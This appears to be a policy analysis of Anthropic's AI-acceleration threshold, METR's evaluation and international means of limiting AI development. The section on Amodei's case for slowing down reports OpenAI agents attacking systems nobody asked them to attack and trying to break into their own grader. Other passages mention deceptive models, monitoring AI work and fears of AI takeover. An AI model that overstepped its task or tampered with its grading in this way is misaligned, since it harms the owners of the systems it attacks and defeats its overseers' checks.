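Anthropic also says that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

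Conditional promises like these make more sense than a promise to stop alone, because a company gives up less when its rivals hold back too. But they require evidence that is hard to get, because companies keep their strongest models and much of their safety work secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a clause applies. The clauses also do not require a delay in the most likely situation, a close race among companies with mixed safety records, because no company has a clear lead and the industry is not fully careful.

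### November 2026: a threshold met by expectation

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's wording changed as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, the company warned in its prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and stated in the system card that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met.

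Both statements can be true because the policy's threshold can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff, and the system card says that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to that. METR (2026), which tested the model before its release, also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress across successive models, and Anthropic may count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. The November determination rests on "what we expect from future models" and on the company's overall rate of progress.

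The policy defines a doubling as two years of normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year, a company triples its compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in compute. At double the pace, a year would bring:

9 × 9 = 81 times

The pace of progress must be twice what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the speedup, and likely that the trend will lead to still faster progress.

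Counting expected progress is sensible, because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. This resembles the safety margin in a planetary boundary. But outsiders cannot check a company's finding on whether it has reached a limit without seeing its forecasts.

### What METR found, and what it could not publish

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as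 fast.

Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the pace was estimated to have increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would easily count as a substantial part. It is doubtful whether the pace has doubled, since the confidence interval extends well below two.

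Researchers who had seen the private evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that by November Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had been crossed, a view she described as her own.

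The public version of Anthropic's August risk report was more reassuring than the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher, but wrote that the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have told readers much more.

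Before the August report drew criticism, METR (2026) had found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The February report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment, including forecasts for future models, according to Zinner, and an analysis of what might slow further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. The forecasts matter especially because the determination five days later was based on expectations. The prospectus did not identify the future models or give the rate of progress Anthropic expected.

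### What the policy required next

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. Its plans at this level are to:

- carry out ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers;
- log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including from its own AI systems;
- test its models systematically for harmful tendencies;
- become better at finding holes in its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
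- publish risk reports on all this, with review by at least one independent expert body.

Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the industry than it promises to meet alone. Under that standard, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a hostile government could not steal its models, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves.

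The clause about having a clear lead could have required a delay only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no rival was close. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written two months earlier that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. In the prospectus, the company said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) had by then asked the whole industry to slow down. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Eleven days earlier, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 had described that model's effect on research as "in line with current trends". The two statements are compatible if the trend was steepening, but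 few readers of the system card would have guessed that it was.

His other reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents also tried to break into the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet.

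He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study and correct such behaviour. He proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, setting common safety standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first.

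*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. Speed limits would stop AI from taking over its own development completely (full recursive self-improvement), and a further rule would pace the most advanced AI. Amodei still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

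By that time, evaluators had started work inside Anthropic, and Amodei described the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards the framework, which it hopes to formalise. The company has also published data on how it divides its compute. These measures make a limit easier to verify, but they do not themselves slow anything down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not pace itself alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If that reading is right, Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to pursue recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants the law to restrict.

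### Should the leading company set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks Amodei is sincere but should not be trusted with the decision. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February supports the claim that it can revise its proposals. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is easier for a company to accept if it is ahead.

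Karpf's sharpest criticism is that the evaluators, unlike the supervisors inside banks to whom Amodei compares them, don't have the government and the threat of fines behind them. An evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff for a fraction of their pay may also soon want a job there. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

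The best reply is that somebody has to go first. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Amodei argues that a leading company can spread good practices because other companies copy whatever helps it recruit staff. In his November essay, he goes well beyond self-regulation and asks for a law that would bind Anthropic too.

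METR's work also counts against the Enron comparison so far. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, and it published findings that made the company's own public report look too reassuring. But Anthropic chose what METR could publish and can end the arrangement. Karpf is right that such evaluators cannot restrain a company on their own, though they can provide evidence that lawmakers would otherwise lack. He also wants regulators to make more use of existing law, which would not require Congress to agree on a new speed limit.

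### Which promises survived

Companies kept the promises that let them continue to grow. Filters and tests cost money, but Anthropic and OpenAI could still release stronger models. If they had kept a promise to stop, they would have fallen behind their competitors. Anthropic withdrew that promise, and OpenAI made its own easier to adjust. Downs and his co-authors found the same weakness in treaties, which states tend to keep when little is at stake.

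The thresholds still made important information public. Without one, Anthropic would have had no determination to disclose, and METR would have had no definition to check it against. The threat of outside penalties may also have encouraged the disclosure. Companies can face lawsuits if they mislead investors in a prospectus, and two days after the determination, Zinner could find no announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. California can also fine a large developer for breaking the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, but Anthropic keeps a separate document for that law, so its voluntary policy can promise more without the same legal risk.

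## What could hold states to a limit on AI if no global body can punish them?

The United States and China could hold each other to a limit on AI if each could inspect the other's data centres and both preferred mutual restraint to a race. Most other substitutes for global sanctions bind companies or smaller states. The UN Security Council can order sanctions that every UN member must apply, but the United States and China can each veto any sanctions against themselves.

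### What exists in December 2026

The UN's two AI bodies can inform governments but cannot direct them. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the 40-member scientific panel summarises existing research in one report a year, plus shorter briefs. It has no power to inspect a laboratory or demand a company's data. In June 2026 it warned that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The United States objected even to this limited panel. United Nations records show that the General Assembly appointed its members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against.

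The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meets for up to two days a year. GDN Online reported that the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, was not meant to produce a treaty. The closest thing to a negotiation in the mandate is a consultation with governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will hold before the General Assembly next reviews its digital policy.

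On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He set a deadline of one year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The contents he proposed include common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, but no caps (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to start the talks.

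Two weeks earlier, France had launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies signed on 9 November, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The next day's list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By 23 November, President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed at the start, but neither early list includes the United States, China, Google, Meta or SpaceX, which owns xAI.

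The companies that signed the Paris Call promise to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and companies and governments will share warnings about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines, no common limit on risk and no consequence for a signatory that does nothing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the text lacks means of enforcement. The French and Dutch versions call for urgent results in "verification", but the version Canada published on the day of the signing omits the word.

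The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have dealt with each other separately. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI by November. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). An incident channel may stop a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country can build.

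### Laws that reach foreign companies

A government can require companies to follow its rules if they want to sell to its people. The EU's AI Act, which is backed by fines, covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Macron similarly wants to make market access conditional on accepting the principles of the Paris Call.

European regulators have shown that they can penalize companies with foreign owners. In May 2025, Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, €530 million over its transfers of Europeans' data to China. TikTok had millions of European users to lose, so it could not simply ignore the regulator.

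A company with less at stake can leave. In 2024, Meta withheld new AI models from the EU, saying its rules were unpredictable. The law is also hard to enforce against models that anyone can download. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still run DeepSeek's published models on their own computers.

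Market access gives the least control over developers using models to speed up their own research, which is what worries Amodei and Pachocki most. A developer can do that without selling the model in Europe. If a law did hurt American companies badly, their government could also retaliate. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

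Small countries have even less to bargain with. Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wants to make sales conditional on a "kill switch" that could cut off a company's models in an emergency. But a company that refused would lose only a market of fewer than 300,000 people. Her idea would work much better if many small countries put the same clause in their contracts.

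### The chip supply

Advanced chips depend on a few suppliers, including TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. If they and their governments cut off a country that broke a limit, that country would have trouble expanding its computing power.

This leverage has already changed behaviour in at least one smaller state. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. G42 had no supplier comparable to Nvidia, and in November 2025 the US government approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to the company on condition that it met security and reporting requirements.

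China is harder to hold to a limit. The United States has restricted chip exports to it since October 2022, but smugglers have got around the rules. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. China is also building its own chip industry. An American export official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Nvidia made far more, but the restrictions give China a strong reason to catch up.

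China also has leverage. Wu reports that it responded to American tariffs with export controls on rare earths and cut supplies to the United States and other countries. The American chip restrictions are also hard to see as a penalty for unsafe AI. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. If access to chips depends on trade bargaining, China cannot expect to get more of them by showing restraint on AI.

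Hardly any country could put this kind of pressure on the United States. American companies design most of the chips, ASML's machines contain American parts, and Taiwan relies on American military support. The Dutch government could in theory block sales to American chip factories, but it would be confronting its most powerful ally.

### Can outsiders check what the chips are doing?

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity and cooling and are visible in satellite images. But those images don't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors need access to the chips, the staff or the records to find out.

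In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to verify compliance. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. They overlap deliberately, so that a state that defeated one would still have to get past the others. But many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them.

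In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie and colleagues proposed enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a small processor that checks that the chip follows agreed rules. The processor could do this without showing the chip's data to a foreign inspector, which would help states that fear espionage. Older chips would not have the processor, so for years inspectors would need other methods to check them.

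The approaches that rely on people are the most developed. METR's work inside Anthropic showed that outsiders can learn a good deal this way, and the audited compute reports Lifland proposes would make some of it routine. But Anthropic had invited METR. A Chinese inspector in an American laboratory, or an American inspector in a Chinese one, would be much less welcome.

Monitoring works best when the forbidden activity needs a very large site. Algorithmic progress, and the modest training runs behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models, weaken checks aimed only at the largest clusters. Inspectors would have to cover more and smaller sites each year, or the agreement would have to restrict research into better algorithms, which is even harder to observe.

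Nuclear testing is easier to police than AI training because other countries can detect the shock waves. A training run sends out no such signal, so verification requires a state's consent, and if the state withdraws it, others cannot be sure whether it is complying. Guterres warned in September that isolated, unverifiable pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

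### Courts and liability

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. If the nonprofits won, the companies would face something close to a cap, and a judge could punish them for contempt if they broke it.

The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts ban unlawful business practices. The plaintiffs argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They say they were harmed themselves because they had to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case has a reasonable chance.

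Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of its evidence from the defendants. It opens with the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, which the company did not discover until days later, and it quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". When a company warns the public about its own technology, its opponents can use the warning in court. If the suit succeeds, other companies may well become less candid.

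The remedy is a harder problem for the plaintiffs. A judge who accepts that past break-ins were unlawful could order the companies to prevent new ones without ordering a halt to all development. Appeals could take years, and Congress could override the state law. An injunction also would not bind Chinese developers or any American company the plaintiffs did not name. Still, a San Francisco judge has more power over most of the world's leading AI companies than any UN body.

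Courts can also make companies pay for harm after it happens. The Paris Call asks governments to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The prospect of paying encourages companies to take care, but a company can't lose more than it owns. According to the complaint, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. Liability is therefore much better at preventing harm like a bank hack than at preventing a disaster that would bankrupt the company.

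### Promises that depend on what others do

States, like companies, can promise to keep to a limit for as long as their rivals do. Each state then knows that if it cheats, the others will stop holding back, as in the pause in nuclear testing. States can make this threat without a central authority.

A treaty can set a similar condition for taking effect. The Montreal Protocol on ozone could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had joined. For AI, the condition could be a share of the world's computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues with the research group Epoch AI, found that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in March 2025 and China about 15%. If the treaty required members to hold 90% of that capacity before it took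 effect, neither country would have to start without the other.

The same clause would let either country block the agreement by staying out, just as missing ratifications have kept the nuclear test ban from taking effect. Conditions also don't make anyone want to cooperate, as Dannenberg's 2016 experiment suggested. The threat to resume racing works only if cheating is caught before the cheater wins, so a conditional promise depends heavily on fast verification.

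### Trade measures on the ozone model

An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade bans by forbidding members to sell chips, chipmaking machines or cloud computing to non-members, or to buy AI services from them.

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus modelled a group of countries that put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Low tariffs were enough to persuade most countries in the model to adopt a modest carbon price, but a high carbon price was much harder to sustain. For AI, this probably means that trade measures could support an agreement on testing and reporting more easily than one that stopped the next generation of models.

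AI differs from CFCs in two ways that weaken the comparison. Customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerators but not the download of a model. And DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, while AI companies have no comparable substitute for stronger AI.

The effect of a trade bloc also depends on which countries join. The Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chipmaking equipment, have signed the Paris Call. But if they joined a bloc without the United States, its members would cut themselves off from most of the world's AI computing. A bloc with the United States but without China could put heavy pressure on other countries, but it would mainly encourage China to finish building its own supply chain.

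### A draft treaty with penalties

The most detailed proposal for a binding limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Aaron Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped the development of more dangerous AI while leaving today's safe applications available.

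The draft contains caps, monitoring and a response to violations:

- No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP has to declare it and accept monitoring.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips has to be in a declared facility that the coalition's technical body monitors. The body also tracks the production of new chips.
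- Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify, including work on more efficient training.
- Members share intelligence about suspicious sites, and the technical body can demand an inspection.
- If diplomacy fails, members may use trade restrictions, sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans, or appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they may sabotage AI projects with cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy hardware by military force.

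The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is very strict, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, used 38 times as much compute. With the limit of 16 chips, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could break the cap only very slowly. By Aguirre's estimate of chip speeds, 16 H100s running at full speed would take about two years to reach it.

Scher and colleagues also address the algorithmic progress that weakens other FLOP limits over time. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match Llama 3.1 405B after about two years. Their draft therefore bans the research behind such improvements and lets the technical body revise the thresholds. The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because two people can come up with a good idea about algorithms using only a whiteboard. The ban would also criminalise a large part of an academic field.

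Under the draft, members may act against any state that tries to build superintelligence, even one that has left or never joined, so a country could not avoid the penalties by withdrawing, as Canada did under Kyoto. Each member may act without an order from a global body. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, although lawyers disagree about whether that right covers a strike on a danger that has not yet appeared.

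Such a threat would be formidable against a smaller state, but the last steps are barely credible against a nuclear power. If American intelligence suspected a hidden data centre in China, a missile strike could start a war over an ambiguous photograph. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the great powers will deter each other anyway, because each can sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. The threat of cyberattacks may make them somewhat more cautious, but without agreed limits, each side would have to guess what the other will tolerate. The MIRI draft would at least define the offence in advance.

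The penalties also do nothing to bring in the first members. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. A treaty with penalties would help two governments that had already decided to stop, mainly by deterring either from changing its mind and anyone else from taking up the work they had stopped.

### Who would get how much?

MIRI's cap does not need to be divided into shares because the same ceiling applies to every training run, but its effects would still be unequal. Countries whose companies trained large models before the treaty could keep using them, while a newcomer could never legally train an equivalent. The nuclear test ban similarly favours countries that had already tested weapons.

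States would have to divide any limit on deployment scale or total compute among themselves. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and about 75% of the AI supercomputing capacity in Pilz and colleagues' data. China has about 17% of the people and 15% of the capacity. These shares are approximate because the dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, but the gap is far larger than any likely error.

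Suppose governments froze the world's AI compute at its present level and called that level 100. The three rules that Kulionis and colleagues applied to Switzerland's climate budget would give very different results. The last row uses the same ability-to-pay formula with rounded 2024 figures for workers and output.

| Rule | United States | China | Everyone else | Change for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
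| Present use | 75 | 15 | 10 | None |
| Equal shares | 4.2 | 17 | 79 | Cut of 94% |
| Ability to pay | About 2 | About 18 | About 80 | Cut of 97% |

Dividing the cap by present use would write American dominance into law, and 95% of humanity would have good reason to object. Equal shares per person would require the United States to switch off more than nine-tenths of its AI chips, which no American government would accept. Even if the cap were ten times today's total, an equal share would give the United States 42% of today's total, well below the 75% it already has. The cap would have to be about 18 times today's total before an equal share covered present American use, and a limit that loose would restrain hardly anyone for now.

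China would do slightly better under either of the other rules than it does today. It could therefore support equal shares without losing anything, and the United States would probably see the proposal as an attack.

Trading shares would reduce the conflict. Countries with unused shares could lease them to American companies, which would then keep their data centres running. The payments to other countries could be very large, so the US Congress might object to this almost as much as to the cut. Participants at the Barbados summit made a more modest request for regional pools of chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power.

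Some of the gap also comes from counting compute where the chips are. When an American data centre answers a question from a student in India, the compute counts against the American share. If it counted against India's share instead, American use would look smaller, much as Switzerland's environmental footprint looks smaller when officials leave out imported goods. But companies would have to report where their users are, and many Indians would dislike using their national share on a service that an American company controls.

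### What could hold the United States and China?

The table gives a judgement of how strongly each substitute could bind the two leading powers and smaller states if governments chose to use it.

| Substitute | United States | China | Smaller states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign laws and market access | Weak; companies can withdraw and Washington can retaliate | Weak, except for companies with many customers abroad | Moderate |
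| Control of chip supply | Almost none | Moderate, and probably declining | Strong |
| American courts | Potentially strong for companies | Almost none | Weak |
| Mutual promises with verification | Potentially strong | Potentially strong | Moderate |
| Trade bans against non-members | Weak | Moderate if the United States takes part | Strong |
| Sabotage or military force | Dangerous and barely credible | Dangerous and barely credible | Strong |

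Smaller states are the easiest to bind, but binding them is least urgent because the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing capacity in Pilz and colleagues' data. Controls on other states would matter mainly later, to reassure the United States and China that no one else would overtake them while they held back.

Each government has the most power over its own companies. Beijing can order a Chinese developer to stop, and Congress could give an American regulator the same authority. ABC News reports that Democrats who won back control of Congress in November stress the need to regulate AI. An international agreement would therefore need to convince each government that the other was enforcing a similar rule at home, rather than punish anyone directly.

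It is much less certain whether the United States and China want a freeze. The United States leads, so a freeze would protect its position, but American officials may think they can win outright. China might welcome a halt because it is behind, or it might see a freeze as a way to keep it behind. Serious incidents could change both governments' minds, because a government that fears losing control of its own AI has less to gain from being first.

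The two governments could find out at low cost by exchanging lists of their largest data centres and letting each other confirm the number of chips in a few of them. This would not reveal what the chips were doing or limit their use. But a government that refused to have its chips counted would hardly accept inspection of what it was training on them.
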